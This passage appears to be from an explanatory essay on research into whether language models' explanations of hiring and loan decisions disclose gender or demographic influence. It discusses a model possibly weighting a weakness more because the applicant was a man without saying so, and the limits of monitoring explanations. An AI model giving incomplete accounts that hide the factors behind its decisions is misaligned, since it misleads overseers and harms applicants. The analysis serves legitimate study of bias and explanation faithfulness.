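
A single pair like this is also weak evidence, because the model answered each version only once, with random sampling on. Across 1,290 applications, the female version had a net advantage of 4.3 percentage points. The published p-value implies that about 210 decisions changed, roughly 130 in favour of the female version and 80 in favour of the male one. The imbalance is good evidence of a gender effect, but many of the changes must have had another cause, and in those cases an explanation that didn't mention gender may have been accurate.

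A model's failure to mention gender also doesn't prove that it concealed its reasons. Christopher's test score was a real weakness, and the model may have given it more weight because he was a man, but produced no text saying so. Its explanation would then be incomplete but not false. Arcuschin and colleagues treat explanations as output to monitor, not as a record of the model's internal computation.

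Mentioning gender or race doesn't prove that it affected the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics far more than the other models and sometimes called them irrelevant to a loan. The method counts such remarks as mentions, so it can exclude a factor whether the model relied on it or only dismissed it. So although the method found no unmentioned gender bias in Grok's hiring decisions, this isn't evidence that Grok treated women and men alike.
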